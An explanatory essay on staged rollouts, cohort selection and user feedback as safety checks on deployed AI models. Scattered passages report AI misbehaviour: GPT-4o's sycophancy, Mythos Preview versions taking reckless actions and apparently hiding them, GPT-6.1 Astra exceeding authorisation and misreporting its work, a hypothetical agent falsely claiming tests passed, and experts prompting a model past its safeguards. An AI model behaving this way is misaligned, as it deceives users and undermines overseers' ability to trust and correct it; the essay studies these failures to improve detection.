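# Staged rollout and user reports as a safety check on deployed AI models

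## What the check is and which faults it can catch

In a staged rollout, a company releases a new or changed AI model to successively larger groups of users and decides at each step whether to continue, pause or withdraw it. The company watches how the model behaves with the first group (the cohort), asks those users to report anything that looks wrong, and releases the model to more people if nothing serious turns up. Companies do this because evaluations, the tests they prepare and run before release, cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Production traffic, the real requests that users send and the answers they receive, is far more varied.

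How well the check works depends on the fault. Some are obvious from a single answer, while others would go unnoticed by someone who used the model every day for a year. The fault can also lie outside the model.

### From the model to the screen

The core of a language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed until the company trains the model again. For a given text, the weights determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

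When a user types a question, the company's software first puts other text in front of it, including the system prompt, which is the company's standing instructions to the model. Routing software then sends the combined text to one of many groups of machines. There the serving software runs the model's weights on specialised chips, gets a probability for each candidate token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Many companies also run a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that flags requests or answers as risky. A flag may block the answer or trigger a fallback, in which a less capable model handles the request.

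Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that companies update these layers on their own schedules, often without changing the model's public name. Between March and May 2026, they repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names and recorded the identifier that OpenAI attaches to each answer to mark the configuration behind it. Four of the names included a date, which developers take to mean a frozen version, but one of those four returned 163 different identifiers. No single identifier accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any of the six names. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the identifier covers, so the result is good evidence that the system behind the answers keeps changing, but weak evidence that the answers do.

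In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model to other software) and compared the probabilities of the first token returned. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at one hosting company, Fireworks, and about 0.8 at another, Chutes. Their method does not distinguish new weights from new chips, though the difference hardly matters to a user whose application has just stopped working.

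Faults have entered at each of these layers. In April 2025 the fault was in the weights. OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger.

A few words in a system prompt can do as much damage. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying model. That is the company's own account. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a milder case with a measured effect in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In April 2026 it told Claude Code, its programming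 tool, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

Classifiers can change the answers users get without any change to the main model. Anthropic deliberately launched its Fable 5 model with a classifier that blocked it from answering almost all biology questions, knowing that harmless questions would also go to the weaker Opus 5. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, and biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 fell by about 85% in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A user asking about blood test results that month could easily have concluded that Fable 5 itself had improved.

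Some faults come from the software that serves a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August and September 2025 that sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in load balancing raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Hardware can also cause faults, though the known effects are smaller. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex performed slightly worse on some older machines, which the company then took out of service.

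Ordinary monitoring misses most of these faults. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) argues that an endpoint can be up, fast and apparently healthy while its answers drift. The paper's system, which repeatedly samples answers to a fixed set of prompts, flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier.

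So a company that stages its new models but pushes prompt edits and server changes to everyone at once leaves unchecked most of the routes by which faults can reach users. Anthropic drew roughly this conclusion after the Claude Code faults. It promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less intelligent, along with soak periods, which are fixed times that a stage must run before the next can begin.

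### Where the practice comes from

Software engineers were releasing changes in stages long before language models existed. In a canary release, the first stage sends a small share of real traffic to the changed system, so that faults show before most users meet them. The name comes from the caged canaries that miners took underground, which succumbed to toxic gas before the miners did. *Canary Release* (2014) credits the description of the technique to Jez Humble and Dave Farley's book *Continuous Delivery*, and notes that the remedy for a bad release is simply to send users back to the old version (a rollback) until the problem is fixed.

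Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who keep large services running, adds the idea of a control. Engineers apply the change to one part of the service, the canary, and compare it with the rest, the control, to decide whether to continue the release. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. Limiting the faulty version's traffic limits the harm, but it also makes the errors hard to see on a graph of total traffic. They become clear when engineers plot each version separately.

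The failing web service in the example returns an error code, and Google recommends error codes and response times as the best things to watch in such a case. A faulty language model usually returns a fluent answer on time, with no error code. Evidence that the answer was bad has to come from elsewhere, often from a person's complaint.

An A/B test is similar to a canary release, but the company randomly gives users the old or the new version and measures their behaviour. *Canary Release* advises keeping the two separate, because a canary should find a regression (a change that makes the system worse at something it did properly before) within minutes or hours, whereas an A/B test may need days to reach a statistically sound result. Google, by contrast, calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". The two are hard to keep separate for language models, because a modest loss of quality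 shows up only when many answers are compared. In 2025, OpenAI routinely ran evaluations and had in-house experts try a new model, then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, both as a safety check and to measure the model's popularity, before releasing it more widely.

AI has a separate tradition of staged release, which had a different purpose. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, and wanted time to study the risks at each size. Meanwhile, OpenAI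 monitored public forums for signs of misuse and found some discussion of it but very little actual misuse.

The stages of GPT-2's release were different model sizes. Each version was available to everybody once it was released, and nobody can roll back weights that people have already downloaded. A company that starts with hosted access can also lose control of the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion started as a hosted service and that its weights leaked 12 days later. To use staged rollout as a check for faults, a company needs to keep the model on its own machines, where it can decide each day who gets which version.

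### How visible a fault is to one user

Users can recognize some faults from a single answer. If someone asks in English how long to boil an egg and the answer switches to Korean halfway through, they can tell that something has broken without remembering how the model behaved last week or asking anyone else. This kind of fault has happened in Codex, where a bug in the software that picks tokens made the model change language mid-sentence. Tibo puts the share of affected sessions below 0.25%. An unexpected refusal is just as obvious to the user, who may not know whether the company intended it.

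Other faults are visible only by comparison. Suppose a shopkeeper has a model summarise her invoices every month. In March the summary flagged that she had paid a supplier twice. In April, after an update, the summary reads just as smoothly but misses another double payment. She would find out only by checking the invoices herself or running them through the old version. Lower quality is usually hard to spot in a single output, and so is a change in tone, since one flattering answer from GPT-4o could pass for a kind one. The comparison also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI ran an A/B test on the flattering model, and the users in it seemed to like its answers.

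Some faults can't be seen in any single answer. A model might recommend one of two equally good hotel chains 55 times in 100 instead of 50. Each recommendation would be defensible, and someone who read ten of them would find nothing wrong, because the bias shows only when many answers are counted. A harmless real case is the overuse of the word "goblin" by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A single goblin in a metaphor would not look like a fault, and OpenAI established the rise by counting. Faults with rare triggers are hidden for a different reason, which is that the answers most users get contain no trace of them. The extreme case is a backdoor, behaviour that somebody has planted to appear only when a particular trigger is present.

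These degrees of visibility overlap. Heavy users read many answers, and a few model versions later some of them had noticed the goblins themselves. Faults in the same layer can also differ in visibility. In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed two faulty changes to its serving software within about a day of each other. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token, and on Sonnet 4 Anthropic could not reproduce that fault even after a long investigation. A fault's visibility also doesn't determine its severity. Stray Thai characters are a nuisance, while a model that writes normal English but encourages a distressed person's worst impulses can do real harm.

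### The five links

User reports can stop a fault only if five things happen in order. Some cases drop out at each step, and these losses compound.

1. The fault must occur in the cohort. In March 2026 a bug in Claude Code repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. An unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when its staff tested the public version.
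2. Somebody must notice. The share of affected users who realise that something is wrong is the notice rate. During the routing error of 2025, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and the same recoveries presumably hid it from many of those users.
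3. Those who notice must tell the company. The share who do is the report rate. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so a user who shrugs and tries again leaves the engineers with little to examine.
4. The company must recognise a pattern. Anthropic had complaints about Claude in early August 2025 and could not tell them from the usual grumbling. It opened an investigation only late in the month, after the reports had grown more frequent and had not gone away.
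5. The company must act. Before the GPT-4o update some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The evaluations and the A/B test looked good, so OpenAI launched anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

The GPT-4o case also shows that stages help little when they are short. OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear, so it changed the system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday. The last four links worked fairly fast, but the fault took three days to recognise and the rollout took only two, so every intended user had the model before the fault was recognised.

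## Choosing who gets the model first

The first stage of a rollout reveals a fault only if someone in that stage uses the model in a way that triggers it. A company can start with its own staff, vetted organisations, volunteers, paying customers or a random sample of all users, and a large release often goes through several of these groups in turn.

A company may release a model to a small group first for reasons other than finding faults. If the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the company may use trusted access, which gives vetted people early or fuller access and keeps the capability from everybody else. A detection cohort, by contrast, is a group the company picks because faults are likely to show there. People often confuse the two because both look like a cautious first stage, but a company can run a long and careful trusted-access programme and learn almost nothing about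 how its model behaves with ordinary users.

### Trusted access: Mythos and Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. In the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason and said that a limited set of partners would use it for defensive cybersecurity. According to the software developer Simon Willison's (2026) summary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the company argued that the software industry needed time to prepare because Mythos was so good at finding security flaws. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation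 among the members of the programme, Project Glasswing.

That is a sensible list for the purpose, because these organisations maintain much of the software that attackers would target, but their users are likely to detect only a narrow range of problems. An engineer who uses Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in firewall code will soon notice if it reports ones that don't exist. She has little reason to write to it in Amharic or tell it that her marriage is ending. If Mythos had shared GPT-4o's tendency to flatter people in distress, Glasswing could have run for a year without anyone noticing.

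Anthropic said it was restricting its largest and most expensive model to big firms for security reasons, but outsiders also suspected another motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports speculation that the company was short of computing power at the time. Either motive would lead to a small first group that was not chosen to find faults in everyday use.

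Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, share the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. These trusted partners were therefore not testing the public's product, and their experience provided little evidence about Fable 5's extra safeguards, including the classifiers that turned away many harmless requests.

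Expert users are quick to find the faults they know how to look for. Within days, security specialists at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, worked out how to prompt Fable 5 past some of its safeguards. Their report reached the US government, which imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic took both models offline. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

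OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections.

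OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). According to its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "over the coming days". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identifies the first organisations as members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the head start was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities.

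The release was most cautious with advanced cybersecurity work, which had its own slower schedule. The ordinary version of Astra would review code for security and patch it, but would refuse to write a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI opened the more advanced uses to a small group of alpha testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everything else, the first organisations got the model only days before the paying public, which left little time for reports to arrive. GPT-4o's flattery took three days to recognise, even with every intended user on the new version.

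A company doesn't always choose the trusted group alone. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the US government asked OpenAI in June to give GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. The government was concerned about security, and a list chosen for that reason is even less likely to include people who would notice a clumsy answer about a child's homework.

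Vetted organisations can still be good at detecting faults if the company chooses them for the work they do. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, on early trials with complex legal tasks, and the trading firm Jane Street on its own coding benchmarks. Firms like these have private test cases and staff who know what a correct answer looks like, so they can notice a subtle decline in the model's performance in their field. The page includes only praise, as is usual for launch pages, so it doesn't show what faults the testers reported. A fault at such a firm can also do serious harm. A bad contract clause may bind a client for years, and a security partner may be using a model with fewer safeguards to work on software that millions of people use.

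### Staff

Staff are the easiest first group to gather. They work near the engineers, can share a whole conversation when something goes wrong, and have usually seen earlier versions of the model.

The best evidence for starting with staff comes from OpenAI. In 2026 it gave a limited group of staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and monitored how they used it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this exposed unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added safeguards, and then restored limited access. This is the company's own account, and it supports OpenAI's long-standing argument for releasing models step by step, but a company has little reason to invent an admission that its tests were inadequate.

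Anthropic had a comparable experience with Mythos Preview. Its staff received an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes rare but worrying incidents from testing and early internal use, in which the model took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks. In a few cases, earlier versions of the model seemed to hide what they had done.

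These were faults in agentic work, where a model uses tools and carries out many steps by itself. Staff at AI companies routinely use models for this work. A risk report from Anthropic, for example, lists coding, data generation and other agentic work as the heavy internal uses of Mythos Preview. Staff will therefore see a model delete the wrong files long before they see one give poor advice about a tenancy dispute. They also know how to phrase a request, and after a bad answer they may rephrase it without thinking, where a beginner would be stuck.

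Keeping a model among staff protects the public from most of its faults but exposes the company's own systems. The same Anthropic report discusses the possibility that a model with broad access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or alter the results of its safety research. Both companies therefore now run a check before the staff stage too. Anthropic held an alignment review, which looks for signs that the model would act against its developers' intentions, before it let staff use Mythos Preview. OpenAI requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. It also ran Astra through a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, where its monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as they did for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a simulation reproduces some of the variety of staff use without giving the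 new model access to real systems. But the tasks still come from inside OpenAI, so the simulation is narrow in the same way as staff use.

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in ChatGPT and Codex in October, before any outside user had the model. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), which draws on reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model fell short on staying within what the user had authorised and on how it reported its work to the user. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations.

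The reports describe researchers raising concerns from tests, not employees complaining about a tool they used at work, so the case supports evaluations rather than staff use. In particular, it supports running the same evaluations on each new version, which is how a regression shows up. It also involves a fault that user reports are bad at catching. Suppose a coding agent skips half the tests but writes that it ran them all and they passed. That message is the user's main evidence about the work, so she has nothing to report until the software breaks, perhaps weeks later, and by then she may blame something else.

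### Three faults in Claude Code

A staff cohort may not catch every problem, even in a product the staff use themselves. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, but when three separate changes made it worse in March and April 2026, the company at first could not reproduce the problems through internal use or evaluations.

| Change | Introduced | Ended | Models affected | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
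| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits, but the tool felt less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter messages, worse code |

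In the first change, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had found that Opus 4.6 on high thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic deliberately accepted that trade. The tests may well have measured the loss correctly, but Anthropic could not learn from them whether customers would accept it. Users soon began to complain, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the change nearly five weeks after making it.

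The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic's servers keep recently used text in a temporary cache, which makes it cheaper to process again, and clear it after a period of inactivity. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the cached text would be gone anyway, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. But a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Each deletion also made the servers process text afresh, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

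Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of software tests. Staff used the tool throughout, but many ran internal builds meant for trying out new features, and a server experiment that applied only to staff made the bug harder to reproduce. The display change mentioned earlier also largely hid the bug from staff who tried the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later asked Opus 4.7 to review the faulty code along with the other code needed to understand it, and the model found the bug, though Opus 4.6 did not.

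The third change was the length limit, which also restricted the model to 25 words between tool calls (the points at which it runs a command or edits a file). Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt, measured the effect of each, and traced the 3% drop to this limit. It found the same drop in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is very hard for users to notice. It was even harder to notice in Opus 4.7 because Anthropic introduced the limit on the day it launched that model, so no customer had ever used it in Claude Code without the limit.

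The first two faults were both active from 26 March to 7 April, and each of the three faults affected a different share of users. The complaints therefore looked like evidence of a broad, inconsistent decline with no single starting date.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. Staff can only check the version they run, so this directly addresses the weakness that the idle-session bug exposed. It has little downside beyond making new features somewhat less convenient to test. Even on the public build, though, Anthropic's employees would still be mostly experts doing expert work.

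It also promised a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It did not say how long its promised soak periods would last, and the three faults suggest that no single length would do. A one-hour soak could not have caught the idle-session bug, because the bug started only after a session had been idle for an hour. A few days would have produced plenty of affected sessions, since people leave sessions idle when they go to lunch or go home. A gradual rollout would also have let engineers compare customers with and without the change, which might have revealed the extra processing before anyone complained.

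Waiting would have helped less with the other two changes. The length limit had already passed weeks of internal testing, which amounts to a soak period, but the group testing it could not see the fault. Users complained about reasoning effort soon after that change, and the delay came afterwards, while Anthropic tried to keep the new default. A soak period gives reports time to arrive, but someone must still be willing to stop the rollout in response.

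### Volunteers and paying customers

Opt-in testers choose to try something unfinished. OpenAI launched Astra with an experimental opt-in feature in Codex. A long session eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can consider at once. Codex used to handle this by compressing the earlier work into a summary, which could lose details such as why a particular fix had failed. The new feature lets Astra keep notes and search the earlier text. Users had to turn it on by editing a settings file, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

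People who edit a settings file to get better notes probably have long sessions and strong opinions about the notes, so these volunteers are likely to notice if the notes are wrong. They also know what they changed and when, which makes their reports easier to use. And they have accepted some risk, so a fault does less harm to them than to someone who never asked for the feature. But they can't show how the feature works for people who would never open the file. Volunteers also tend to be forgiving, and a tester who expects flaws may not report one that would drive an ordinary customer away.

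Paying customers are a far larger group. According to OpenAI figures reported by Nolan, ChatGPT had more than 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users in April 2026. Although subscribers are a small share of all users, releasing a model to all of them at once is closer to a full launch than to a canary release.

Subscribers are good at noticing a decline in work they do every day, and some of them measure it. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said during the Claude Code trouble that his team had recorded a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% figure came from a different test and concerned only one of the three changes, so the two can't be compared. Kennedy also warned that inexperienced developers would not catch the flaws and would put them into working software. If he is right, the customers most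 harmed by a fault are often the least likely to report it.

A cohort of subscribers leaves out people who use the free version, and probably under-represents those who chat casually or live where a subscription is expensive. Large employers may be missing too. OpenAI switched Astra off by default for enterprise customers at launch and let each organisation's administrators enable it. This protects companies from early faults but also removes many of their accountants and personnel managers from the group that might find those faults.

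### A random slice of everyone

Random selection is the only method here that reproduces the full mixture of users, with students, programmers, lonely people and people who mix languages in roughly their usual proportions. It also lets the company compare the new model fairly with the old one. If volunteers complain more than other users, the new model may be worse, or volunteers may be more likely to complain. If the groups are random and large enough, a difference in behaviour between them is good evidence that the new version caused it.

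A company can give the new model to a share of requests or a share of users. If it selects requests, one person may get both the old and new models on the same day and struggle to judge either. A small share of requests can also reach a large share of users, as happened with Anthropic's routing error in 2025. Selecting users and keeping them on one version gives them time to notice a change in tone or quality.

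The people who get a new model first also need to have used the old one. In April 2026, Anthropic's pricing page showed some people a $20-a-month plan that did not include Claude Code, which the company's head of growth described as a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. New customers are a reasonable group for testing prices, but they would be a poor group for finding regressions because they have no experience of the earlier version to compare against.

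A small random slice of users may include very few people who use the model in a rare way. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users writes in a particular language, that is 90,000 people, but a random 0.01% slice would include only about nine of them. A larger slice would include more, but it would also expose many more people to any problems with the new model.

Users chosen at random have not agreed to test anything, and some could not cope with a fault. If a model encouraged delusions, a staff tester would be annoyed and report it, but a randomly chosen user might believe it. This is a good reason to give the model to staff and volunteers first. It doesn't justify skipping the random stage, because a launch to everyone would reach the same vulnerable people along with all the others.

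For uses that are both rare and risky, a company can recruit a detection cohort directly. It might pay speakers of less common languages to use the new model for their normal tasks, or ask counsellors to hold realistic conversations with it about grief and self-harm. Counsellors would recognise a dangerous reply that a distressed person might welcome. The same cohort could test several releases, so its members could compare the new model with earlier ones, which new sign-ups can't do. But after a year of looking for faults, they would no longer use the model quite as ordinary customers do, so the company would have to replace some of them occasionally.

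## Collecting reports that engineers can use

Even a well-chosen cohort helps only if its members report what they notice, and few people do so unprompted. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers at Google who used an AI assistant in the company's internal programming software. Over nine weeks, the developers sent it about 36,000 messages in some 6,300 conversations. Each answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers used them on only about 200 answers (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations. Members of the public may give feedback more or less often than professionals using their employer's tool.

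A rate that low can hide a rare fault. The Codex language-switching bug, for example, affected at most 250 sessions in 100,000. If users voted in 2% of all sessions, engineers would have at most five votes about the bug among roughly 2,000. Annoyed users probably vote more often than that, but engineers could still easily miss their votes.

People report far more when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis in which researchers asked a small group to give feedback on every completed analysis and received 96 submissions for 111 conversations. A company could get that rate from a recruited detection cohort whose members agree to report as part of the job, but not from millions of customers.

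### Six channels

| Channel | What it records | Who tends to use it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A vote on one answer, often with the conversation | Anyone who sees the buttons | Favours very good and very bad answers |
| Structured form | A type of fault and a comment | People willing to spend a minute on it | Favours faults the company thought to list |
| Command in a coding tool | A comment, often with software versions and a session record | Developers who know the command | Misses everything outside coding |
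| Support ticket | A description and account details | Paying customers and administrators | Favours billing, access and blocked work |
| Public post | Whatever the author includes, often a screenshot | Heavy users, especially those with an audience | Favours striking or funny faults, and invites imitation |
| Correction in conversation | The user's objection, straight after the answer | Anyone who keeps trying | Misses people who give up |

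Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are simple to count, but engineers can easily misread them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, cautions that people who vote are a self-selected group and may be more likely to rate notably helpful or bad answers. The share of positive votes is therefore a poor measure of average quality. A sudden change in that share is more informative, as long as the same sort of people are still voting. Developers can also use votes in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

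A feedback command in a coding tool, such as the one OpenAI improved in Codex, can attach technical details that a vote or a public post usually lacks. Support tickets may describe a fault by its side effects. For example, a customer who reached a usage limit early because of Claude Code's idle-session bug would have seemed to have a billing problem, and a support team that treated it as one would have had no reason to tell the engineers.

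Corrections in conversation are much more common than votes. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each message that followed an answer. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive, together more than 13 times the rate of voting. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, their labels matched the model's in 85% of the negative cases and 69% of the positive ones. The model at first labeled pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers added a step to remove them.

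A user's tone is still only a rough guide to whether an answer was wrong. Nam and colleagues point out that people may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

### What a report should contain

An engineer needs enough detail to find the affected conversation, reproduce the fault and tell it apart from other faults. The software can supply much of this detail without asking the user.

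| Field | Best source | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answered | Software | A fallback may have sent the request to a different model |
| Client version (the version of the app or tool) | Software | The idle-session bug was hidden in most command-line sessions |
| Time and time zone | Software | Engineers can match the report to recent changes |
| Language | Software, with a chance to correct it | Some faults may affect only a few languages |
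| Type of fault | User | Engineers can count similar reports together |
| Expected behaviour | User | It helps to separate a fault from a preference |
| Consent to inspect the conversation | User | Without it, engineers may have only the user's description |

Suppose a developer had met the idle-session bug in April 2026. A weak report might have read:

> Claude has got so much worse this week. It keeps forgetting everything.

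That is true, but it would fit dozens of causes. A good report of the same fault might have read:

> **Model and client:** Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (version number attached automatically)
> **Time:** 2 April 2026, 14:10 UTC
> **Language:** English
> **Fault:** Forgets earlier work
> **What happened:** I left the session open over lunch, for about 75 minutes. Since I came back, it has twice undone a fix it made this morning.
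> **Expected:** It should remember why it made the fix, as it did before lunch. A new session works normally.
> **Consent:** You may read this session but no others.

An engineer could test this by leaving a session idle for more than an hour. The lunch break is the most useful detail, but someone designing a form would not have thought to ask about it. A form therefore needs room for free text, and a session record helps when the user doesn't realise that the break matters.

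### Why people don't finish the form

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines how products ask for feedback. The researchers inspected 40 products with generative AI features, found that eight had no feedback tool, and compared the other 32, which included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Next, 24 experts at the online marketplace eBay, including designers, engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists, rated 12 of the tools. Each expert scored three tools on 11 criteria, such as how easy the tool was to find and how clear its wording was. Finally, the researchers built a prototype and interviewed 13 eBay users, who imagined running into a fault and showed how they would report it.

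Many of the feedback tools were hard to find. Some appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it, and some products accepted feedback on the web but not on a phone. The wording was often obscure. One list of faults included "being lazy", and another included "overactive refusal", an engineers' term for a model declining a reasonable request. Some forms allowed only one choice, required a written comment, or had no option for harm or bias. Most products gave no indication of who would see the feedback or what data would be sent with it.

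In the interviews, users readily chose thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer, but some of those who had imagined a harmful answer or a technical fault skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact support. Thirteen people are too few to estimate how common this is, but if it is common, a count of thumbs-down votes under-represents the faults a company most needs to know about.

Frik and colleagues recommend:

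- visible thumbs directly below the answer, with a label such as "Share feedback"
- six to eight plainly worded types of fault, with "Other" at the end and the option to choose several
- a roomy comment box
- a separate "Report a problem" route for serious faults
- a short privacy notice beside the submit button
- confirmation that the feedback has arrived, and a few seconds in which to withdraw it.

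They would make everything after the initial vote optional, because a user who feels obliged to explain may leave without voting. This seems to conflict with the engineers' wish for a complete report, but having the software fill in the technical fields would resolve much of the conflict. For a staged rollout, I would add "worse than before" to the list of faults, since the company is looking for regressions.

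The study tested whether people could find and understand a form. It did not run the prototype in a live product, so it can't show that better forms bring in more reports or help engineers fix faults sooner. eBay funded the research, employed two of its authors and reviewed the manuscript. However, most of the recommendations are cheap to adopt, and a company could test them on its own users.

### Are corrections in conversation any use?

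Researchers disagree about how much can be learned from the corrections users make as they chat. Liu, Zhang and Choi, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), found that later messages in a conversation often contained negative feedback and that positive feedback was rare. When they had a model rewrite answers with and without the user's feedback, an automatic scorer gave higher scores to the rewrites made without it, which suggested that the feedback was too noisy to help.

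Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the scoring was at fault. They took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and planted four kinds of error in them:

- **Reversed cause and effect.** An answer blames inflation on a rise in interest rates, when the inflation had caused the rise.
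- **Missing detail.** A database command meant to delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account.
- **Swapped name.** A programming answer names the wrong software library.
- **Reversed logic.** An installation goes ahead only if the user is *not* an administrator.

This produced 2,000 flawed answers. A model then revised each one twice, once with a simulated user's correction and once without. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 real examples of feedback from public chat collections. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then chose the better of the two revisions.

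| Errors | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 49.2% | 80.8% | about 81% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 26% | 53% | 54% |

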